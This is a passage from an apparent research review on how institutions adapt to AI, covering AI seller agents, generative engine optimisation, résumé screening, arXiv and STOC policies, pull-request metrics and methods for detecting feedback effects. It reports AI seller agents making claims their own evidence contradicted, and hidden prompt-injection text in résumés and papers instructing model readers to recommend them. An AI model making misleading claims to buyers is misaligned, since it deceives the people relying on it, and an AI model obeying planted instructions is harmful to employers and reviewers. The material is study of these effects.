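The researchers repeated the experiment with five models as sellers, and the descriptions claimed more and more with all five. Four of the models kept their descriptions fairly accurate, and buyers went on choosing tools that worked. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied successful rivals and made an average of 4.7 claims per Amazon description that their own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. Eventually the Gemini sellers' descriptions were so alike that buyers chose by position in the list. The buyers' success rate on Amazon questions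 fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than the 28% expected from random choice.

This is counter-performativity, because the buyers relied on descriptions to tell tools apart and the sellers' response made the descriptions useless. The experiment left out several things that would limit the damage in a real market. Buyers saw no company names, reviews or sales figures, and because each question began a new session, they couldn't learn to avoid a tool that had failed. All ten sellers in a market also ran on the same model, which would make copying worse if some models are more prone to it.

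### Writing pages for AI search

Some website owners edit their pages so that AI search tools, which combine several pages into one answer, are more likely to use and cite them. This is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the research that introduced the idea found that methods such as adding quotations, statistics and citations could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%, with especially large gains for low-ranked sites.

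Chen and colleagues' own comparison is less encouraging for small businesses. It found that AI search favoured big brands and relied far more than Google did on third parties, such as reviewers and independent publications. A small shop can't rewrite what they publish the way it can rewrite its own pages.

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) estimated how common the practice is. They trained a detector on pages before and after GEO editing, and on pages that an AI had merely polished, so that it would learn to distinguish GEO editing from polishing. When they applied it to 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had retrieved for 1,000 real queries, it flagged 8.9%. The share was 7.0% among pages last modified in 2024, 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

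Detection errors could account for a good part of this. If the detector catches 95% of optimised pages but also flags 5% of ordinary ones, then when it flags 8.9% of all pages, only about 4.3% are really optimised. The growth is also uncertain, because in tests the detector's false-alarm rate differed by 10.8 percentage points between ordinary pages written by people and by AI. If the rate is higher for AI-written pages, and these went from none of the sample to half of it, false alarms alone would add 5.4 points to the share of flagged pages, more than half of the observed rise. GEO has probably become more common, but more slowly than the rise in flagged pages implies.

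Owners may also make changes that do nothing. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) describes a prototype that compares a retailer's visibility in AI answers with its competitors' and recommends changes to the retailer's listings. When the researcher artificially worsened one feature of the listings, the prototype identified that feature in 39 of 100 trials, much better than chance. But its recommendations come from correlations, so it might advise a shop to add photographs because popular brands have more of them, even if the photographs don't affect what the AI recommends.

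### Accessibility, or a cost passed to site owners

Jesus and Morrison call agent readiness "a fundamental accessibility requirement". Some of the changes fit that description. Elnaffar and Rashidi added labels to their shop's buttons, including a kind that screen readers announce to blind visitors. A clear total price helps anyone with a budget. Common standards can also save work, because a shop that supports one protocol can serve every agent that uses it. Chicago's wheat grades likewise let buyers and sellers who had never met agree on what they were trading.

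The site owner does the redesign work, but much of the saving in time and tokens goes to the agent's user or developer, and the owner may get little back. Conroy and Galilee advise customers to watch for AI companies that read thousands of a site's pages but send it no visitors. Some of the work also makes up for weaknesses that agents may soon no longer have.

The accessibility argument is convincing when a change gives agents true and useful information, such as a delivery date. It is much weaker when the change only makes a model more likely to choose the product. One seller then gains at a competitor's expense, and the buyer is no better informed. The competitor has to respond, and both sellers have to revise their descriptions again when the model changes.

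### Sites that keep AI out

Other website owners have adapted by refusing access. They can use a robots.txt file to ask AI crawlers to stay away, and a newer addition lets them permit search while refusing training. Crawlers can ignore these requests, so some owners pay companies like Cloudflare to block them. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. Search Engine Land reported, from Cloudflare's data, that robots.txt files completely barred AI crawlers more often than any other visitors in 2025. Even so, training's share of crawler requests rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026).

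Blocking AI crawlers may make a site harder to find. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) found that sites that block Google's AI crawler were less likely to appear in the AI summaries above Google's search results, even though Google still had access to their content. This is a correlation, and the sites that block the crawler may differ from the rest in other ways that explain it. If many reliable publishers keep AI out, agents will see a web that overrepresents sellers and others who want their attention. A lender has a similar problem when it has repayment data only for the applicants it approved.

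Blocking can also reward agents that don't identify themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that three of four large merchants blocked test agents that identified themselves, but the same three let in an AI assistant working through a person's ordinary browser. The law on undeclared agents is unsettled. In August 2026 an American appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose shopping agent worked inside customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself.

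Payment might persuade some site owners to stop blocking AI crawlers. PPC Land's *Cloudflare stops charging AI per crawl and starts paying per answer* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare said it planned to stop charging AI companies for each crawl and instead pay sites when an AI answer used their content. Owners who now block crawlers would then have a financial reason to write pages that AI tools tend to quote.

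## How employers, publishers and workplaces adjust to AI-written work

Website owners rewrite their pages so that AI systems can read them, whereas employers, publishers and software companies receive work that people have written with AI. Models have made applications, papers and code much quicker to produce, but people still need about as long to judge them. An institution can have another model judge the work, or it can give written work less weight and ask for something else.

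### Which applications AI screeners prefer

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models that screen résumés favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common, removed the summary at the top of each, and had several models each write a new one from what remained. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger.

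Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, and found that the five most biased models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, had a "self-preference" of 67 to 82%. This figure is the difference between two selection rates, so at 82%, GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also had 18 people judge some of the pairs. The three models tested this way consistently chose their own summaries, even where the judges preferred the human-written one.

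Models' tendency to favour their own text may largely be a preference for model-written text in general. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. With human judgments as the measure of quality, none of the three models significantly favoured itself over the other two.

Real screeners usually see more than a summary. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the results from 1 to 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, the most favoured model's letters scored 0.45 points above the average and the least favoured model's scored 0.53 below. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points.

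Small differences can still matter near a cutoff. In the worst case, the stronger 25 candidates for a job used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the weaker 25 used DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25, beyond the roughly two who would have dropped out anyway because of chance variation in the scores. Pagan and colleagues worry that poorer applicants will lose out because they can afford only models like Llama, but that seems doubtful because commercial chatbots also have free versions.

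*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that open models' screening decisions were unstable when resumes presented the same evidence of competence in different wording and layouts.

### Why applicants have a reason to conform

Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for four interview places, so each has a 40% chance. One of them starts writing with a model whose output the screener favours, which makes that person 1.5 times as likely as each of the others to get a place. That applicant's chance rises to 57%, and everyone else's falls to 38%. If all ten switch, each has a 40% chance again. If one of them then goes back to writing unaided, that person's chance falls to 28%. Each applicant therefore has a reason to use the model, even though nobody is better off once they all do.

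An advantage of this size is plausible. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in which human-written and model-written versions of the same résumés competed for four places. Across 24 occupations, versions written by the screening model were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Applicants also don't need to know which model an employer uses. In Pagan and colleagues' test, the screeners broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters, but agreed much less once they were given the CV. They most rewarded similarity to the job advertisement, which almost any chatbot can provide.

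Employers can weaken the incentive. Telling the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61%, and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut the figures to 30% and 23%. The vote is less impressive than it looks, because even two extra judges who tossed coins would halve GPT-4o's bias, to 41%, while also halving the panel's ability to tell good summaries from bad ones.

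If applicants all moved towards the screener's preferred style, their applications would conform to it, though the applicants themselves might not change. But these experiments show only what the models prefer, because the researchers wrote the applications themselves and no one in Pagan and colleagues' sample had applied for the job.

### What happened in a real job market

Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs, provides evidence that people have changed their behaviour. On 19 April 2023 it gave some paying members a button that wrote a cover letter for the job they were viewing. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analysed about 5 million cover letters from the months before and after. Nearly 65% of the members with access tried the tool, and it wrote 16.8% of all the letters. Users mostly sent its drafts with little or no editing.

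Members with access to the tool sent letters that matched the job post more closely than letters from members without access, by 0.16 standard deviations. Among those who used the tool, the estimated effect was 1.31 standard deviations. Access also seemed to raise the chance of an employer's reply by about 5%, but this result did not hold up well in further checks.

Employers responded by trusting the letters less. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether its writer got a reply fell by 52%, and it fell most among employers who had recently hired on the site. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and letters written without it lost value too. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so the tool may not have caused the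 whole change, but some form of AI writing is the most likely cause.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the same site to explain why the letters had mattered. Before language models, tailoring a letter took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job. A letter one standard deviation better tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After language models arrived, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. Michael Spence's argument about qualifications would predict this, because tailoring a letter had become easy for able and less able workers alike.

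Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which cover letters carry no information, and the most able workers were hired 19% less often. Pagan and colleagues cite this result as direct evidence that the drop is happening now. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the months after the tool appeared.

The human employers on Freelancer.com had thus learned to give less weight to a close match with the job post, the feature that AI screeners rewarded most in Pagan and colleagues' test. An employer who uses a model to screen applicants may again give a close match more weight than is now justified.

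### Hidden text for AI readers

Some applicants try to influence the screener by adding text to a résumé in white letters or in type too small to read, which software extracts and passes to the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés and found hidden text in about 1%. More than 90% of it only added material such as extra skills, and fewer than about 200 résumés contained instructions addressed to a model. Hidden skills also work on older software that counts keywords, so applicants who add them may not be responding to language models.

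Researchers have also hidden prompts in their papers to manipulate peer review, as in a 2025 case cited by Zhang and colleagues. A hidden line might tell any model reading the paper to recommend it. This is gaming, because it improves the review without improving the paper. It works only if a reviewer gives the paper to a model, but banning reviewers from doing so offers little protection, since many at the conference that Abdulhai and colleagues studied seem to have ignored a ban. Zhang and colleagues describe the known cases outside hiring as anecdotal, so it is unclear how common hidden prompts to reviewers are.

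### Publishers ask for more than a paper

Scientific publishers have mostly tried to resist AI-written work. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to the site's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month.

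Boboris says AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and calls the new rule a stopgap. The rule makes submissions scarce again, so someone who can generate ten papers a month has to decide which two are worth posting, but it doesn't provide any evidence about a particular paper.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), a blogger on astronomy and open publishing, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month, even if researchers using AI are producing good work faster. Total submissions rose to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported, though they might have risen further without the limit.

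Several of arXiv's other rules require evidence that a model can't easily supply. Its computer science section now expects review articles and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere, as The Decoder reported. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Authors also risk a year's suspension if they leave in unchecked model output, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

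STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional AI review of their papers for its 2026 edition. For 2027, its programme committee made all submissions public under their authors' names, limited each author to five submissions, and required a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee says it made these changes because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

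A video is imperfect evidence of understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. But a video is harder to fake than a few more pages of text, and public submission puts the author's reputation at risk if the paper turns out to be empty. The rules don't seem to have kept submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

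Like the employers on Freelancer.com, arXiv has shifted from judging the text to judging the person's record. This protects it from a flood of generated work, but it favours people who already have a reputation or know someone who does. It is now harder for a talented newcomer to stand out by writing something good.

### When a software company counts pull requests

Software companies have gone furthest in reorganising around AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized company told its developers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer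 more than doubled, from a monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after adoption, using coworkers' output in the same month as a baseline. This gives an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise happened for everyone at the same time, and could be due to better models, automated review or something unrelated. AI's effect is therefore between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

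Developers can game a target like this by splitting one change into two. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total. The increase also followed each developer's use of AI, with only a small change at the date of the announcement.

The company changed how it checks code more than how it counts it. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse more of the changes afterwards, but that is a weak test of quality, since code can work today and still be hard to maintain.

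This company may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study. Throughout the study, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The review rate for pull requests with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused most of it.

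More pull requests needn't mean much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. In app stores, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

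Demirer and colleagues suggest that people have become the bottleneck. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

(½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

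A company that counts pull requests would record most of the increase in code and miss the bottleneck. It would also have a reason to move people to whatever work AI speeds up most. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Suppose a developer made ten pull requests a month in either kind of repository before AI, and now makes 14.4 in new repositories or 11.2 in old ones. If developers are split evenly between the two, the average gain is 28%. If managers move people until 90% of them work on new code, the average gain is 41%. The count rises even though the tool hasn't improved and the old programs may need the work more.

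### Rewriting code for agents

The difference between old and new repositories also gives companies a reason to rewrite old code in a form that agents handle better. The researchers couldn't tell whether age caused the difference, because the newer repositories also used more modern technology. They did not examine whether anyone had restructured code for AI.

Adding instructions for coding agents takes less work than rewriting the code. Many software projects now include a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells agents how to build and test the program and which conventions to follow. It does for a codebase roughly what llms.txt does for a website, and a new human colleague may find it useful too. Such files show that developers are adapting to agents. To show that the adaptation works, one would have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without the file, or before and after a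 rewrite.

### What would count as an institution conforming

An employer that uses a model to sort applications but keeps the same jobs and criteria is only using a tool. AI led STOC to require videos, but the requirement makes a generated paper less likely to succeed, so it is a defence. An employer would be conforming to its model if it redefined its jobs around the skills its screener detects most reliably, and the same screener then became better at identifying people who do those jobs well.

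The software company comes closest. It changed how it reviews code, most likely because it had far more AI-written code to review. If the new process suited the models, the same agent's work should have been accepted more easily afterwards. He and colleagues didn't test one agent before and after the change, but their figures show no sign of this. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests that month, after allowing for size.

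## How to tell a better model from a changed world

Ordinary test scores can't show whether a model has improved or its surroundings have come to suit it better. Developers usually run the newest model on the newest data, so a higher score can come from either change or both. He and colleagues' figures for coding agents have the same limitation.

### What a test score includes

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much a model's surroundings can matter even when the tasks stay the same. It puts an AI agent in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent plays through a "harness", software that connects the model to the puzzle and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results for two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses.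 The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own memory features, such as preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations.

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so only with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for the model's predecessor:

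| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The newer model's score with the adapter is 37.3 points higher than the older model's standard score, and there are two correct ways to divide that rise between the model and the adapter. On the standard harness, the newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one, which leaves 29.7 for the adapter. When both models used the adapter, the newer one scored only 0.1 higher, which leaves 37.2. The results differ because the older model had almost no room to improve once it had the adapter.

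Other models gained even more from a change of harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material roughly tripled its models' scores. Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a test of the vendor's own product.

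The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, since a harness solves nothing without a model. OpenAI argues that its setup matches how people use its models, and ARC Prize argues that a common setup makes comparisons fair. Both arguments are reasonable because the two scores measure different things.

The adapter is part of the product and the puzzles stayed the same, so this is not an example of conformity. But an agent at work also depends on websites, records and other people's code, and these can change after its deployment without anyone listing the change as a new "harness" next to the score.

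Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the difference between learning and steering as a sum. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, the replacement's error once deployed is

Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error in the world as it was, which learning reduces. The bracket is the increase or decrease in error that comes from changing the world.

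The lender's errors fell from 20 borrowers in 100 to 12. If the new model would have misjudged 17 in 100 of the original borrowers, learning accounts for three of the eight points, and a change in the borrowers or their records accounts for the other five. Testing the new model only on new borrowers gives the 12 but not the 17, so it can't separate the two causes. Even the five points may not be an effect of deployment, because an economic boom could have produced them. And if the original borrowers were in the new model's training data, 17 is probably too low, so the three points probably overstate the effect of learning.

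Automatic monitoring can miss the effect too. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested DDM, a common monitoring method that raises an alarm when a model's error rate rises. DDM failed in every scenario, partly because the simulated feedback could make the model more accurate. A second method, ADWIN, monitors the incoming data instead of the errors. It often detected the change, but its alarms don't distinguish feedback from ordinary drift.

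### Testing a model that has not changed

The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the deployed model and never retrain it. The investigator also has to preserve its harness, instructions and tools, since ARC-AGI-3 shows that changing these can change performance. If the copy does better on newer data, the improvement can't come from a better model.

Suppose a shopping agent that is never updated completed 70% of its tasks when it was released and completes 80% of similar tasks two years later. Over the same period, a similar model that was never deployed goes from 70% to 76%. Six of the deployed model's ten points match the other model's gain, so something made the tasks easier for both. The other four points are specific to the deployed model, perhaps because site owners tested their pages with it.

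Detecting a four-point difference takes a large test. With 1,000 separate tasks for each of the four percentages, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 5.4 points either way. With 10,000 tasks for each, it is about 1.7 points. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the margin if they tend to fail on the same ones.

The six shared points may also be conformity rather than drift. A shop that publishes a plain-text version of its pages for one company's agent makes them easier for every language model to read, including one that nobody uses. The second model controls only for changes that have nothing to do with AI or that help all models equally. If the whole web is adapting to language models, subtracting the second model's gain removes much of the effect the investigator is looking for.

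Human performance is a useful third comparison. Suppose new groups of people, recruited each time so that practice doesn't help them, complete 84% of the tasks on the old pages and 86% on the new ones:

| | Old pages | New pages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model, frozen | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Similar model, never deployed | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| People | 84% | 86% | 2 points |

Two points of the improvement now look like a general gain in clarity. Another four appeared for both models but not for people, as one would expect if sites were adapting to AI in general. This split is rough because people started closer to 100% and so had less room to improve, and because sites may have changed their code for other reasons that happened to help software.

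Archived pages can help identify why a frozen agent now succeeds more often. The investigator can run the agent on a saved copy and on the current page, then undo the page's changes one at a time. If removing the plain-text version lowers the success rate but restoring the old layout does not, the plain text probably made the difference. The site's records may then show when and why the owner added it.

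Saved pages often lack a working search box or checkout, so they suit tasks like finding a returns policy better than tasks like placing an order. A model may also have seen the old pages in training, which would raise its score on them and hide some of the improvement. Outsiders can freeze an open-weight model by keeping a downloaded copy, but a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own service.

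### Holdout groups

A frozen model shows whether the world now suits it better, but not whether deploying it caused this. The most direct way to find out is with a holdout group of people or cases that a company deliberately keeps outside the model's influence.

The company chooses a comparison group at random before deployment and keeps treating its members under the old rules. The model still makes predictions about them, but nobody sees or acts on these. Later, the company compares how accurate the same version of the model was in each group. An economic boom or an ageing population affects both groups alike, so a large difference in accuracy suggests that deployment caused it.

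In Hardt's video example, a holdout group would watch for two minutes instead of the predicted ten. Checking that group once would reveal this gap, which ordinary tests would miss no matter how many were run.

If the model is right about 80% of the exposed cases and 76% of the holdout cases, the company needs about 1,700 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the exposed group is much larger than the holdout group, about 900 holdout cases are enough.

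Running a holdout group for too short a time can be a bigger problem than including too few people. Fybish and Susnjak report that feedback effects may appear only after a model has been in use for a while, so a month-long holdout could miss a habit that takes a year to form. People in the holdout group may also hear about the model from friends and change their behaviour, which makes the groups more alike and the effect look smaller than it is.

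"Outside the model's influence" also needs a definition. A lender that exempts some applicants from the model still has to decide whether to give them loans. If it uses its loan officers' judgement, the comparison is between the model and the officers. If it lends to everyone in the group, it pays for the defaults.

### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), that an institution can run before it has a model. For each case, the institution tosses a coin to choose one of two predictions, such as "will default" or "will repay". It acts on that prediction as though it were real and records what happens. It then compares the two groups' outcomes with a standard statistical test such as chi-squared.

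The coin is essential, because people whom a real model or an expert labelled risky would differ from the rest to begin with.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many cases the test needs. If the outcome occurs at rate *a* after one prediction and at rate *b* after the other, the number in each group is

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)<sup>2</sup>] / [2(*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>],

where 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The Mexican credit-card experiment found that a large difference in interest rates changed default by 2.5 percentage points. If a risk label had an effect of that size and raised default from 17.5% to 20%, the formula would give about 1,900 borrowers per group. For a rise of half a point, from 19.5% to 20%, it would give about 49,000.

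These numbers are too low for planning a study. The formula gives the study size at which the result just reaches the threshold on average, so a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the numbers should be about twice as large.

For a test on real data, Gower-Winter and Krempl used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. They treated the position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position seemed to matter in the men's section (*p* = 0.014) but not in the women's (*p* = 0.87). They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size to see how often the test would detect an effect:

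| Sample size | Men's section | Women's section |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

Gower-Winter and Krempl count detections in the women's section as false alarms. This assumes position has no effect there, but a non-significant result doesn't establish that. The effect in the men's section was also tiny, and clicks were rare. When they rebalanced the data so that half the cases were clicks, the test detected the men's effect in 23.4% of samples of 1,000. The example shows how hard it is to detect a small effect on a rare outcome, but it isn't a test of predictions in the ordinary sense.

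The method has other limits. Its simple version compares averages, so if a risk label makes half of borrowers more careful and drives the other half into default, the two effects can cancel out. It also needs outcomes that occur reasonably soon, and borrowers can take years to default on a mortgage. It shows whether predictions change outcomes, but not whether the change would make a particular model more accurate.

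Few hospitals could ethically give patients random predictions of death. A lender could limit randomisation to cases where its model is undecided, such as applicants near the line between two interest rates. It should also store every prediction with its outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that even a complete record may not be enough if the score is a smooth, fixed function of what the lender knows about each person. Applicants with the same details then always get the same score, so the lender can't see how a different score would have affected them. Adding a little randomness to the scores makes that comparison possible.

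### CheckerBoard, a test based on deliberate errors

Predictions can also change which cases turn up. If a certain kind of spam gets past an email filter, for example, spammers will send more of it. Gower-Winter and colleagues proposed the CheckerBoard method in 2024 to detect this kind of change in a stream of cases.

An email provider could use this method by ignoring its real filter and labelling every short message as spam and every long one as genuine, then swapping the labels every 1,000 messages. Within each block, it checks whether correctly labelled messages became more or less common between the first 100 and the last 100. It then uses a statistical test to compare the changes for correct and incorrect labels across all the blocks. The swapping separates feedback from ordinary drift, because a trend unrelated to the labels should continue when they switch.

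Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 repetitions for each setting. Where predictions had no effect, it raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs. They call this promising, but they had set the significance threshold at 1%, so 20% is far too many. In a version where predictions drove similar cases away, the method raised false alarms in 10% of runs and detected the weakest real effect in only 4%. It always detected effects a hundred times stronger.

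It also worked well on real loan and drinking-water records after the researchers added artificial feedback to them. It failed on credit-card data, where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. No one had yet tried it on naturally occurring feedback.

CheckerBoard detects cases that are still changing, so it finds nothing once a model and its surroundings have settled into a stable state. In the simulations, its detection rate fell noticeably when a realistic classifier handled a quarter of the cases, because that classifier quickly stabilized the stream. An investigator who arrives years after deployment could therefore find no effect because the world has already finished adapting to the model. Few banks or email providers would also agree to make as many deliberate mistakes as the method requires.

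### Estimating feedback from three successive models

A company that retrains often may be able to estimate feedback strength without an experiment. In Hardt's model, where an outcome is partly a stable signal and partly a response to the prediction, each retraining changes the prediction by β times the previous change. Three successive predictions for the same video are therefore enough:

β = (third − second) / (second − first).

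The first three predictions in the video example were 0, 2 and 3.6 minutes. This gives 1.6/2 = 0.8, which is the correct value. The company can also work out the part of viewing that doesn't depend on the model, which is the second prediction minus β times the first, or 2 minutes. It can then calculate that retraining will settle at 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 minutes, long before it gets there. (With regularisation, the ratio has to be multiplied by 1 + δ.)

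When a model scores many items, Hardt combines the changes for all of them into one estimate. If feedback is stronger for some videos than for others, the company can calculate β separately for each video.

The method fails if anything else is changing at the same time. Suppose predictions have no influence, but people have more free time each month, so that successive models predict 4, 5 and 5.5 minutes. The formula gives a feedback strength of 0.5 even though the true value is zero. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates β once the stable signal or the feedback varies over time, unless the investigator knows more about how they vary.

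Small errors also matter more as retraining settles down. Late in the video example, three successive predictions might be 9.6, 9.68 and 9.744. If the middle one is 0.02 minutes too high, the estimate of β falls to 0.44. If it is 0.02 minutes too low, the estimate rises to 1.4, which would mean that predictions grow without limit. The method therefore works best soon after deployment, while predictions are still changing a lot.

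A holdout group can remove the drift from the estimate of β. If people watch a video for 2 minutes when the platform ignores its predictions, and for 3.6 minutes when it acts on a prediction of 2, then β is (3.6 − 2)/2 = 0.8. Both figures come from the same month, so it doesn't matter whether people had less free time the month before.

### Score cut-offs and staggered releases

Investigators who can't run an experiment can sometimes find one that happened by accident, as with the score cut-offs in Wisconsin's dropout warnings.

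Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off requires a record of their exact scores and many cases near the cut-off. In Wisconsin, fewer than 1% of the students were close enough to the main cut-off to be included, which left the estimate very uncertain. The result applies only to people near the cut-off. It can also mislead if people know the cut-off and push their scores just above it, as a borrower might by making one more deposit.

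Search engines have used scores to decide which advertisement goes first, which creates a similar cut-off. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21% over the second slot's usual rate.

A staggered release provides another comparison. If a company launches a tool in some towns in March and in others in September, then for six months the second group shows what would have happened in the first without the tool. The investigator first checks that the towns were following similar trends before March. But companies rarely choose their first towns at random and may start where they expect the tool to do well. The number of towns also matters more than the number of residents, because two towns allow only one comparison between towns, even if a million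 people live in them.

Staggering a rollout by town can capture effects that spread from person to person better than an ordinary holdout group can, because people influence their neighbours and colleagues more than they influence strangers far away.

### How much a platform could change behaviour

All these methods measure what a model has done. Performative power is a measure of what a company could do. To calculate it, an investigator chooses an outcome, such as which search result people click, and a set of changes the company could make to its software. Formally,

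*P* = the largest value, over all changes *f*, of the average of dist(*z*(*u*), *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*)),

where *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*) is what that person would do after change *f*, and "dist" measures how different the two are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a company with no performative power can do well only by learning, because it can't move anyone. A company with a lot of power may also gain by steering.

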